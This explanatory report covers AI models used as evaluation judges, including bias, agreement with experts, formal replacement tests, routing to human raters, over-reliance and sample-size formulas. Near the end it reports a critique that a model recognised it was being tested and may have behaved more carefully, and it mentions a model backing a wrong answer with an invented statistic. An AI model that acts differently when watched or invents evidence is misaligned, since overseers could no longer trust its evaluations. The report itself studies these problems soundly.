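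To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and padded each one by repeating its list in different words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91 percent of the time, while GPT-4 did so 9 percent of the time. These models are old, but the largest judge in Narayanan's study also gave scores that correlated with length, although length explained little of the difference it found between systems.

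Measuring how often an AI judge agrees with people can't reveal a bias they share. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study, for example, preferred longer documents. To detect that preference in a judge, a developer has to test the judge on pairs in which the longer answer is known to be worse.

#### Self-preference

A judge may also favour text from its own model. This is difficult to prove, because the model's answers may be better. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10 percent higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25 percent higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, so the researchers drew no conclusion.

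In *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (Hu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), either people or GPT-5 gave instructions for recreating a picture over 15 rounds, while GPT-5 wrote all the drawing code. Human evaluators rated the two sets of images about equally at first but clearly preferred the human-directed ones by the end. GPT-5 rated the two sets almost equally overall, and in early rounds it rated the images made from its own instructions higher.

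This may be self-preference, or GPT-5 may be poor at judging whether a drawing resembles its target. DeShong and colleagues tested for favouritism towards a judge's own model family and didn't detect any. The maker of the health assistant can easily reduce the risk by using a judge from a different company than the assistant's model.

### How well do the experts agree with each other?

How often an AI judge agrees with human raters means little unless we also know how often the raters agree with each other. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI systems on real professional tasks, reports both. Experts compared pieces of work without knowing whether a person or an AI system had produced them, and each comparison took over an hour on average. OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the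 time.

It is tempting to read this as a judge that is almost as good as an expert. Suppose that one piece of work in every pair really is better, that all pairs are equally difficult, and that graders make mistakes independently. If an expert is right with probability *p*, two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.71, so *p* is about 0.82.

If the automated grader is right with probability *q*, then

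*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.66, so *q* is about 0.75.

On these assumptions, the grader is wrong in 25 percent of comparisons and an expert in 18 percent. This seven-point gap is larger than the five-point gap in agreement. A perfect grader would agree with the experts 82 percent of the time, so a grader could agree with the experts more often than they agree with each other. If the grader shares some of the experts' mistakes, its true accuracy is lower than 75 percent.

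A grader like this could still help a developer compare two models over hundreds of tasks, as long as its errors didn't favour one of them. It would be a poor way to decide whether a single piece of work was good enough to send to a client.

### A formal test for replacement

Deciding whether 66 percent is close enough to 71 percent requires a rule. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose one in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It tests whether the AI judge represents a panel about as well as one of the panel's own members does:

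1. At least three people and the AI judge rate the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items.
2. The researcher sets aside one person's ratings and checks, for each item, whether that person or the judge is closer to the remaining raters. A tie counts for both.
3. The researcher calculates *ρ*ⱼ, the share of items on which the judge is at least as close, and *ρ*ₕ, the share on which the person is.
4. A statistical test shows whether there is good evidence that *ρ*ⱼ > *ρ*ₕ − *ε*. The allowance *ε* reflects the judge's lower cost.
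5. The researcher repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

For example, suppose three clinicians rate 100 of the health assistant's answers. The maker sets aside the ratings of one of them, Dr Shah, and checks whether she or the judge is closer to the other two. They tie on 80 answers, the judge is closer on 8, and Dr Shah is closer on 12, so *ρ*ⱼ is 0.88 and *ρ*ₕ is 0.92. With *ε* = 0.2, which Calderon and colleagues use for experts, the judge wins if its score is significantly above 0.72, which it is (*t* = −3.6, *p* < 0.001).

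An allowance of 0.2 is generous, because the judge would still pass if every clinician were closer on 15 answers and the judge on only 5. An allowance this large may be acceptable for judging tone, but for dangerous advice the maker should choose a much smaller one before seeing any results.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed the test with at least one prompting method. The exception was MT-Bench, the set of questions on which Zheng and colleagues had reported 85 percent agreement. The results are compatible because Zheng and colleagues excluded ties from that figure, while Calderon and colleagues counted them.

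Under this test, an ideal judge always gives the panel's majority answer when raters choose between categories. A judge can therefore pass while ignoring a minority that objects for good reason.

The test also requires the same people to rate every item, which is often impractical with crowdworkers. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the AI judge's, and measures whether agreement falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth of its original value. If human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so agreement with the judge included must be credibly above 0.56.

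Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judge passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best of up to five prompts for each combination. The higher figure is probably somewhat too high, since trying several prompts on the same items gives a judge more chances to pass by luck.

Whether an AI judge passed depended more on the task than on the model. All 11 models tested on a set of restaurant reviews passed, while none passed on judging persuasiveness. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed with at least one prompt on 16 of 20 datasets, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so on 8 of 17.

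Results on a set of photographs with known correct labels provide some evidence that the test works. Human raters were right 94 percent of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the raters passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

A model can pass with a whole panel of raters but fail with a group within it. Four models passed on the DICES chatbot conversations, which raters from different backgrounds had judged for safety. When Omar and colleagues tested the models against each of 13 demographic groups separately, three failed with Latino raters. Only Gemma-3-12B, a small open-weight model, passed with every group.

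### When is replacement defensible?

An AI judge can replace human raters only where human ratings are suitable evidence for the claim being tested. Even a judge that perfectly imitates clinicians doesn't help show whether patients make better decisions or accept longer waits.

For claims about the assistant's replies, the maker has to choose the panel of human raters before choosing the AI judge. Pharmacists are a sensible panel for rating doses, and patients for rating whether an explanation is clear. At least three panel members can then rate about 100 replies from the same kinds of conversations that the judge will score. The maker should adjust the judge's rubric and prompt on a separate set of replies, so that the judge doesn't pass just because it was tuned to the test.

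The test means little if the human raters barely agree with each other. Omar and colleagues recommend using their test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because a judge that answers at random can pass when agreement is below 0.1. When agreement is high enough, the judge should pass separately on each question the maker wants to hand over to it, and with each group whose views could differ.

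Checking whether a judge catches rare but serious errors takes a larger test. Suppose that 10 of the 100 replies contain a dangerous dose and the judge catches all 10. A judge that missed 25 percent of dangerous doses would get this result about 6 percent of the time, since 0.75¹⁰ = 0.056. The maker could add 200 replies with known dangerous doses. If the judge caught all of these too, its miss rate would very probably be below 2 percent.

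The maker might use the judge alone to check whether replies mention urgent symptoms, while pharmacists still check doses and patients still rate clarity. A judge that fails the test can still save work if people rate some of the replies, or if researchers use a sample of human ratings to correct its scores.

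## How can people and AI judges share the work?

An AI judge that isn't good enough to replace a panel may still be able to do most of the panel's work. Shen and colleagues write that research on supervising advanced AI systems aims both to reduce the time and effort people spend on supervision and to help them supervise. Researchers have proposed several ways to divide the work, and the table applies them to the health assistant's answers.

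| Arrangement | What the AI does | What people do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rubric | Scores every answer | Write the criteria | The criteria leave out something important |
| AI screening | Flags answers that look dangerous | Review the flagged answers | Nobody sees the dangerous answers that the AI misses |
| Confidence-based routing | Rates the answers it is confident about | Rate the rest | The AI is confident but wrong |
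| Rater assistance | Collects evidence or suggests a rating | Rate the answers | People accept a bad suggestion |
| Critics and debate | Points out faults or argues for opposing ratings | Decide which argument is right | The wrong side has the more convincing argument |

Writing a rubric uses people's time efficiently, because a rubric that takes a pharmacist one afternoon to write can guide 10,000 ratings by an AI judge. But the judge will then repeat any gap in the rubric in every rating. Such gaps are easy to leave. In *JudgmentBench*, the better and weaker legal documents got the same score on about three quarters of the criteria.

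Screening has a different weakness, which is that people never see the cases the AI judge misses. Suppose 100 of the health assistant's 10,000 conversations contain dangerous advice, and the judge flags 300 conversations, including 90 of the dangerous ones. Clinicians who read the 300 can clear the 210 false alarms, but they won't see the other 10 dangerous conversations. Reading a random 200 of the 9,700 unflagged conversations probably wouldn't help, since the sample has about an 80 percent chance of containing none of the 10. The maker would do better to have the judge flag anything slightly suspicious and pay the clinicians to read more false alarms.

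### Routing by confidence

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested confidence-based routing and rater assistance together on the 1,918 Gemini sentences that their crowdworkers had checked for accuracy.

Their AI judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that they trained on human fact-checks. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out word-for-word quotations, and explains whether they support each claim. It then rates the sentence as accurate, or as inaccurate if any claim is false.

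The researchers ran the judge 50 times on each sentence and threw out results in the wrong format, which left about 33. The most common rating became the judge's answer, and its share of the remaining runs became the judge's confidence. For example, if 24 of 33 runs rated a sentence accurate, the answer was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.73.

Repeating runs added little information in Tiwari's study because two small models gave nearly the same scores every time. The runs here varied more, perhaps because each included its own searches, and the judge was wrong more often when its runs gave different results.

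People rated the sentences on which the judge's confidence was 0.62 or lower. For the rest, the researchers accepted the judge's answer.

| Method | Correct ratings |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers' majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI judge alone | 87.7% |
| Routing, with unassisted people | 89.3% |
| Routing, with people who also saw evidence | 91.3% |

Routing sent 280 sentences to people, or 15 percent of the total. The AI judge was right about 60.5 percent of these, and the unassisted crowdworkers' majority vote was right about 71.3 percent. Using the crowdworkers' answers therefore gained about 30 correct ratings, which accounts for the whole improvement:

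87.7 + (280/1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) = 87.7 + 1.6 = 89.3.

These figures imply that the judge was right on about 92 percent of the other 1,638 sentences and the crowdworkers on about 82 percent. (An appendix gives the overall accuracy of the crowdworkers' majority vote as 84.7 percent instead of 80.6, still below the judge's 87.7.) The crowdworkers also did worse on the 280 sentences than on the rest, but their accuracy fell much less than the judge's. If it had also fallen to 60.5 percent, routing would have cost money without improving accuracy.

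The saving in work is more impressive than the gain in accuracy. At 5.5 ratings per sentence and 25.2 ratings an hour, rating 280 sentences takes about 61 hours of paid work, and rating all 1,918 takes about 420.

Routing can't correct mistakes the AI judge makes with confidence. The judge was wrong about roughly 125 of the sentences it kept, so even perfect raters could have raised the overall figure to only 93.5 percent. If the maker of the health assistant used routing, pharmacists should still check some of the doses the judge was sure about.

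### What to show the raters

Jain and colleagues tested whether AI assistance could improve people's ratings by dividing crowdworkers into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked without AI assistance, and the others saw different parts of the AI judge's output. The table shows how often individual ratings were right on the 280 uncertain sentences. The 45 percent figure was calculated from the others in its row.

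| What raters saw | AI judge was right | AI judge was wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the judge's reasoning and labels | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Search results with selected quotations were the only assistance that significantly improved accuracy overall. They improved accuracy when the judge was right and didn't reduce it when the judge was wrong. Search results alone made no significant difference, so selecting relevant quotations seems to have mattered.

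The labels caused over-reliance, meaning people accepted the AI's answer when it was wrong. A quotation can be useful even if the judge draws the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose the judge finds a leaflet that warns against taking ibuprofen with blood thinners, misreads it, and labels the sentence "These can be taken together" as accurate. A rater who sees only the quotation from the leaflet has to compare it with the sentence and will probably notice the contradiction. A rater who also sees the word "Accurate" and a fluent explanation may not look at the leaflet.

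Labels and reasoning raised accuracy by about 15 points where the judge was right and lowered it by about 16 where it was wrong. The judge was right about 60.5 percent of these sentences, so the net effect was

(0.605 × 14.7) − (0.395 × 16.5) = 2.4 points,

which is too small to distinguish from chance. With these effects, labels would do more harm than good whenever the judge was right less than 53 percent of the time. They are more useful on sentences where the judge is usually right, but routing keeps most of those away from people. A developer should therefore test an assistant on the items that people will actually rate, because the best design for the whole dataset may not be the best one for the hard cases.

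Telling people how confident the AI was didn't prevent over-reliance. Some raters saw a label with a confidence figure, which was always low on these sentences. When the label was wrong, they were still less accurate than unassisted raters. Raters who saw only a label were also less accurate on the mislabeled sentences, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Everyone who received assistance saw several warnings that it could be misleading. Jain and colleagues also offered some raters a bonus. It made unassisted raters more accurate on the sentences that the judge got wrong (67.1 percent, against 61.4 percent without the bonus), but raters who saw the judge's reasoning and labels relied on them too much even with the bonus.

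Every form of assistance also made people slower. Raters with access to evidence averaged 14.8 ratings an hour in a later round, compared with 25.2 for the unassisted raters who checked the whole set, though part of that difference arose because the later round had harder sentences. At $15 an hour, the slower pace raises the cost of a rating from $0.60 to about $1.

### How practice changed the results

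The 91.3 percent figure comes from that later round, which Jain and colleagues ran to collect enough ratings for a majority vote. The 264 raters saw search results and quotations. Their majority vote was right on 84.5 percent of the 280 sentences, compared with 71.3 percent for the unassisted majority vote in the first round.

However, people from all the earlier rounds could take part, so these raters probably had more practice than the first group. The comparison between the ten groups is fairer. In that comparison, evidence raised the accuracy of single ratings by 6 points. This equals 0.9 points over all 1,918 sentences, less than half of the gain from 89.3 to 91.3 percent. Evidence may help a majority vote more than it helps single ratings, but Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice could also have contributed.

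In a final round, unassisted raters were right on 82.7 percent of all sentences, up from 75.1 percent in the first round. Overall accuracy was 90.3 percent with routing to these raters and 90.5 percent with routing to raters who had evidence, so the benefit of evidence had almost disappeared.

Showing raters the AI judge's whole output (its evidence, reasoning, labels and confidence) lowered their accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences. They were right 70.0 percent of the time, compared with 74.1 percent for raters who worked alone.

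Practised raters may be able to find good sources by themselves. If so, the AI's quotations add little, and a wrong label can still mislead them. But the rise in average accuracy doesn't prove that individual raters improved, because the average would also have risen if less accurate raters had dropped out between rounds.

The maker of the health assistant should therefore keep a small group of unassisted raters in every round. If assisted raters stop doing better than that group, the maker can simplify or remove the assistance.

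### The threshold and the correct answers

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it was among those with the highest accuracy on the 1,918 sentences, and then reported accuracy on the same sentences. This probably makes routing look slightly better than it is, because some thresholds do well by luck.

Luck probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because a range of thresholds below 0.74 did better than the AI judge alone. The final round also provided new human ratings, and the best thresholds for assisted raters were again between 0.62 and 0.72. But that round used the same sentences, so it couldn't show whether the threshold would work on new ones. A developer can avoid the problem by choosing the threshold on half of the items and measuring accuracy on the other half.

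A more serious concern is that the correct answers came from other human raters. Three people specially trained in fact-checking rated each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority's answer as correct. Jain and colleagues reviewed some of these answers by hand and found them very accurate. Still, trained raters probably make more mistakes on sentences that confuse an AI judge than on easy ones.

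A small number of such mistakes could nearly erase the crowdworkers' advantage over the AI judge. Suppose the trained raters were wrong about 15 of the 280 sentences, the crowdworkers made the same mistakes, and the AI judge was right. The original scoring would give the crowdworkers 200 correct ratings and the judge 169. Correcting the trained raters' mistakes would leave the crowdworkers with 185 and the judge with 184.

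This is a worst case, since some errors in the answers would have counted against the crowdworkers instead. Specialists with more time could check by re-examining the sentences on which the AI judge disagreed with both groups of people, without knowing who gave which answer.

The AI judge is also old by the standards of late 2026. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, and crowdworkers might not outperform it on any set of sentences. Jain and colleagues expect people to remain useful in some areas, but a developer has to find those areas again for each new judge.

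### Why teams often do worse than their better member

Most attempts to combine people and AI haven't worked as well as this one. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever partner was better alone (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

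The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. The team did better than either partner by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better.

In an example from the review, Cabrera and colleagues used the same experimental design for several tasks. The AI was 73 percent accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55 percent for people alone and 69 percent for people with the AI's help. The AI was equally accurate at identifying birds, but people were 81 percent accurate alone and 90 percent accurate with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

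This helps explain Jain and colleagues' results. Over all 1,918 sentences, the AI judge was more accurate than people, even when they had its assistance. People were more accurate on the 280 uncertain sentences, so routing gave them the sentences where they could improve on the AI judge's ratings.

The average in the 2024 review is mainly evidence about assistance, not routing, because in more than 95 percent of the systems a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their teams did better than the stronger partner working alone by 0.22 standard deviations on average, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

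*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports a similar review of 420 papers on generative AI. The AI again helped people on average. But in the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, teams scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This fits the case for routing, though other differences between the experiments may explain it.

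For the 2026 review, AI agents found and screened 15,495 records, read the likely papers and extracted the results, while the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. A check of that size can rule out only frequent errors. An agent that was wrong about one paper in ten would have only a 4 percent chance of getting all 30 right, but one that was wrong about one in fifty would have a 55 percent chance. A model from a different family also checked random samples, though the researchers point out that it could make similar mistakes.

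Teams might also do better if people had a chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 decisions with no practice, and only 10 papers included conditions that gave participants the correct answer after each decision.

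The effect of AI explanations seemed to depend on this feedback. With explanations but no feedback, teams fell 0.31 standard deviations short of the better partner. With both, they did better by 0.30, although the 95 percent credible interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Feedback may let people learn when an explanation is unreliable. But Berger and colleagues had only 24 results that combined explanations with feedback, and none of the experiments had varied the feedback, so another difference between the studies could explain the pattern.

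The maker of the health assistant could test the idea cheaply by mixing in answers whose doses pharmacists have already checked and telling half of the raters, after each one, whether they and the AI judge were right. This wouldn't work for questions that nobody can yet answer reliably, where raters most need help.

### Critics and debate

A critic is an AI system that looks for faults in another system's output. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Researchers hope that people can recognise a mistake once an AI has pointed it out, even if they couldn't have found it themselves.

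Jain and colleagues describe the earlier evidence on both methods as promising but mixed. CriticGPT, a 2024 model that looks for bugs in AI-written code, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the AI alone. Critic models can also report problems that don't exist, and those that find more real problems tend to report more false ones.

Debate has helped judges in experiments where the AI systems had information that the judges didn't. When the judges had the same information, they gained little from debate, and extra rounds of argument didn't improve the result.

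Jain and colleagues tested a simple form of debate with one of their ten groups of raters. These raters saw two outputs from the AI judge, one with arguments that a sentence was accurate and the other with arguments that it was inaccurate. They were right 64.9 percent of the time. This was not significantly different from the 67.3 percent accuracy of unassisted raters, but it was significantly worse than the 73.3 percent accuracy of raters who saw only search results and quotations.

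The debate didn't cause over-reliance, but it also didn't help on the sentences that the AI judge had got right. Raters may have ignored it, since it contained twice as much text as the next longest form of assistance. The researchers hadn't trained the model to argue for both sides, and the raters could search the web themselves. The result is therefore only weak evidence against debate in general, though it is good evidence against showing raters two long arguments from a model that wasn't trained to debate.

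A second debater could still help where one-sided arguments mislead people. In Wen and colleagues' study, a model backed a wrong answer with an invented statistic. An opponent could have pointed out that the statistic was not in the passage, and readers could then have quickly checked that one claim.

### How Anthropic tests its models

Anthropic combined several of these arrangements when it tested Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. It described the work in a system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks, dated September 1, 2026. For tests of long conversations on dangerous subjects, the process had these steps:

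1. Anthropic's policy experts described a simulated user, including the user's personality, goals and tactics.
2. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the user's messages, and the new model replied.
3. Each conversation received a grade under a rubric for its type of risk.
4. The policy experts read transcripts and compared the new model's behaviour with that of its predecessor, Mythos 5.

In conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new model responded appropriately 60 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for Mythos 5. The margin of error on each figure was 14 points, so the scores alone don't show whether the new model was better.

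The experts also found that the new model asked more often whether a user was having suicidal thoughts, and suggested disputed substitutes for self-harm, such as holding ice cubes, less often. But it tended to acknowledge that self-harm can bring relief, which could encourage a user to continue. A single score can't show that a model has improved in two ways and become worse in another.

Before the launch, Anthropic changed the model's standing instructions on claude.ai, its consumer service. Under the new wording, the model was not to describe self-harm as effective, even if the user did. Anthropic reports that the change partly fixed the problem. With the claude.ai instructions, the new model responded appropriately 94 percent of the time.

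The company relied on the experts to assess long conversations about disordered eating, and on a Claude model to grade replies to 1,350 pairs of prompts for political bias. A Claude grader may apply the same standard of even-handedness as the tested model.

Anthropic also runs a much broader automated test. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method, the company runs 2,300 sessions for each model, starting from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. An investigator model plays the user, invents the results of the tested model's actions, and can rewind a conversation to try something else. A separate judge model scores the behaviour on about 30 dimensions, such as honesty.

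These tests are less informative if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) examined the system card for the next version, Claude Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 for awareness of being tested in 43 percent of the audit's transcripts, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. By the card's definition, a score that high means the model's internal activity linked this awareness to a choice it made.

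cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness had changed the model's behaviour. If it made the model more careful, the audit's results are too favourable. Human reviewers couldn't correct them by reading the same transcripts, because they would see the same careful behaviour as the AI judge. They would need to compare the transcripts with conversations from real use.

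## How many human ratings are needed?

In a two-stage design, an AI judge scores every answer, people rate a random sample of them, and researchers use the human ratings to correct the judge's average score. The number of human ratings needed depends mainly on how precise the result has to be and how well the judge's scores predict the human ones. Because the sample is random, researchers can estimate how often the judge is wrong across all answers, which they couldn't do if people rated only the answers it flagged or was unsure about.

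Scoring more answers with the AI judge can't replace the correction. Suppose clinicians would pass 80 percent of the health assistant's answers, but the judge passes 90 percent. After 2,000 answers, the judge's figure has a margin of error of 1.3 points, so the interval excludes the clinicians' 80 percent. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, calculated 95 percent intervals from a judge's raw scores in 50 repeated runs, and none contained the true value. Their true values came from GPT-5 instead of people, but the same thing would happen with any human panel stricter or more generous than the judge.

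### Correcting the judge's average

Suppose an AI judge scores ten answers from 1 to 5, and a clinician rates four of them, chosen at random.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Clinician | | 3 | | | 4 | 4 | | 1 | | |

The judge's average for all ten answers is 4.0. For the four that the clinician also rated, the judge's average is 3.75 and the clinician's is 3.0, so the judge scored them 0.75 too high on average. Subtracting 0.75 from 4.0 gives a corrected average of 3.25.

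The clinician's four ratings alone would give 3.0. The corrected figure is higher because the judge's scores suggest that the four sampled answers were slightly worse than the ten as a whole.

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a version with an adjustable weight, which comes to

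estimate = *ȳ* + *λ*(*S* − *s*).

Here *ȳ* is the average human rating, *s* is the judge's average for the same answers, and *S* is the judge's average for all the answers. The weight *λ* sets how strongly the judge's scores count. With *λ* = 1, the formula gives 3.0 + (4.0 − 3.75) = 3.25, as before. With *λ* = 0, it gives the average human rating.

The best weight is roughly how many points human ratings rise when the judge's score rises by one. A judge whose scores are unrelated to human ratings gets a weight near zero, so it does little harm. In simulations, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that choosing the weight from the data typically made intervals 35 to 55 percent narrower than fixing it at 1.

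The correction works because the sample is random, which makes the judge's average error on the sampled answers an unbiased estimate of its average error on all of them, however bad the judge is. If the clinician had picked the four most interesting answers instead, no formula could have corrected the result. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method with several simulated judges that all failed on the same 8 percent of items. The intervals stayed valid, because a poor judge makes this kind of estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

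### Kim's formula

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns this into a way to plan a study. The maker first works out how many ratings it would need if people did all the work. For example, if about 80 percent of answers pass, 200 human ratings give a margin of error of 5.5 points. The maker then looks for a mixed design with an effective sample size of 200, meaning that it is as precise as 200 purely human ratings. The formula is

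1/*n*\* = (1/*N*) [1 + ((1 − *π*)/*π*)(1 − *R*²)],

where

- *n*\* is the effective sample size
- *N* is the number of answers that the AI judge scores
- *π* is the share of those answers that people also rate, so the number of human ratings is *n* = *πN*
- *R*² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's scores can predict, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it)

The 1 inside the square brackets is the uncertainty that would remain even if people rated all *N* answers, because those answers are a sample of what the assistant might say. The other term is the extra uncertainty from leaving some answers without a human rating.

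Suppose *n*\* is 200, *R*² is 0.7 and the judge scores 2,000 answers. The expression in square brackets then has to equal 2,000/200, or 10. That makes (1 − *π*)/*π* equal to 9/0.3, or 30, so *π* is 1/31 and people have to rate 65 answers. If the judge scores only 400 answers, people have to rate about 92. However many answers the judge scores, people have to rate at least *n*\*(1 − *R*²), which is 60.

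The table gives the number of human ratings needed for an effective sample size of 200 with better and worse judges.

| *R*² | Judge scores 400 answers | Judge scores 2,000 answers | Judge scores unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 165 | 144 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 105 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 92 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 36 | 22 | 20 |

*R*² depends on the panel as well as the judge. For the largest judge in Narayanan's study of news summaries, the correlations with human scores correspond to an *R*² of 0.30 for the experts and almost zero for the crowdworkers. With 2,000 summaries, this judge would cut the number experts must rate from 200 to 144, but would not reduce the number for crowdworkers.

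As a rule of thumb, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) suggests using a judge with an *R*² of at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63). In its simulations, each human rating combined with such a judge was as informative as about 1.5 human ratings alone. A weaker judge still helps a little, but may not help enough to justify the work of setting it up.

Which design is cheapest depends on the price of each kind of rating. At the earlier prices of about $16.70 for a doctor's rating and $0.27 for an AI judgement, the design with 2,000 answers costs about $1,630 and the one with 400 answers about $1,640. Having the AI score 1,000 answers and doctors rate 70 of them is cheaper than either, at about $1,440. Two hundred doctors' ratings would cost about $3,300.

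#### When the pilot is wrong

The maker has to estimate *R*² from human ratings, either earlier ones or those from a pilot study, and a small pilot gives an unreliable estimate. If the estimate from 30 rated answers is 0.7, the true value could easily be from about 0.47 to 0.85.

If a pilot study overestimates *R*², the maker will collect too few ratings. For example, if the maker plans for an *R*² of 0.7 and collects 65 ratings, but *R*² is really 0.5, the effective sample size is 126 instead of 200, and the margin of error is 7 points instead of 5.5. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low *R*², or checking how the required number of ratings changes over a plausible range of values.

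The formula also covers only a single average and one rater per answer. If the maker wants an equally precise result for pregnant users, it needs a separate sample of their conversations. If three doctors rate each answer, the maker pays for three times as many ratings, although averaging their scores removes some noise and so probably raises *R*².

### Why a judge often can't save more than half

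An *R*² of 0.7 may be hard to reach for the systems that developers most want to test. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that if an AI judge is no more accurate than the system it judges, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human ratings needed by more than half. "No more accurate" means that the judge agrees with people no more often than the system gives a good answer. The theorem applies when people score each answer yes or no and rate a random sample.

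The proof first shows that no unbiased method can beat the weighted correction described above, which multiplies the effective sample size by at most 1/(1 − *R*²). It then shows that *R*² can't be more than 0.5 in this situation, so the multiplier can't be more than 2.

The second step is easiest to see with a judge that gives each answer a probability *s* of passing, where the probabilities are correct on average. If people pass a share *b* of the answers, their scores have a variance of *b*(1 − *b*). Among answers with the same *s*, human scores still have a variance of *s*(1 − *s*), which is the part the judge can't predict.

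Now suppose the judge turns each probability into a verdict by chance, passing an answer with probability *s*. The verdict is wrong if the person passes the answer and the judge doesn't, or the reverse, which happens with probability 2*s*(1 − *s*). The unpredictable variance is therefore half of the judge's error rate *e*, and

*R*² = 1 − (*e*/2) / (*b*(1 − *b*)).

If the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the system, *e* is at least 1 − *b*. Putting this into the formula gives *R*² ≤ 1 − 1/(2*b*). Since *b* is at most 1, *R*² is at most 0.5.

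A good system rarely fails, and its few failures are hard to detect with a judge that makes just as many mistakes. The table shows three hypothetical judges. Each rates 100 answers, ten of them unsafe, and makes ten mistakes, so all three agree with people 90 percent of the time.

| The judge's mistakes | Reported as safe, without correction | *R*² | Human ratings needed for an effective 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
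| Misses all ten unsafe answers | 100% | 0 | 200 |
| Misses five unsafe answers and flags five safe ones | 90% | 0.20 | 160 |
| Catches all ten unsafe answers but flags ten safe ones | 80% | 0.44 | 111 |

The last column is for a judge that scores an unlimited number of answers. High agreement is therefore a poor guide to how much work a judge will save. The judge in the middle row even gives the correct figure, because its two kinds of mistake happen to cancel out. But the maker can't know that they cancel until people have rated enough answers to check, so the saving is still only a fifth.

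*The RAT* (2026) reports a judge that, like the one in the first row, passed too many failures. Even large numbers of that judge's labels couldn't replace a modest amount of human annotation. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) found that whether a corrected judge gave a more precise result than human ratings alone depended on the judge's accuracy and the system's true score.

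#### How this fits with larger savings

In Kim's example, the number of human ratings falls from 200 to as few as 60, a factor of 3.3. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because an *R*² of 0.7 requires a judge that is better at judging than the system is at answering. Dorner and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if the judge makes at least *ε* times as many mistakes as the system, where *ε* is at most 1, the saving is at most a factor of 2/*ε*. For yes-or-no scores, a factor of 3.3 therefore requires a judge that makes at most 0.6 times as many mistakes as the system.

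On some tasks, a judge model can be more accurate than the model it evaluates. A judge with the official dose limits in its prompt may check doses more accurately than the health assistant gives them, since comparing two numbers is easier than answering a patient. But judging whether a reply will reassure a frightened parent is probably as hard as writing one that does.

Dorner and colleagues tested how far model judges could reduce the number of human ratings needed, using multiple-choice questions and Zheng and colleagues' chatbot comparisons. With yes-or-no scores, the largest possible reduction was less than a factor of two, and often much smaller, except when leading models judged a far weaker one. Judges that gave probabilities did somewhat better, but the reduction was still less than a factor of two for systems of about their own strength. The models date from 2024, but the theorem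 also applies to newer ones, because a stronger judge helps only if the system under test hasn't improved just as much.

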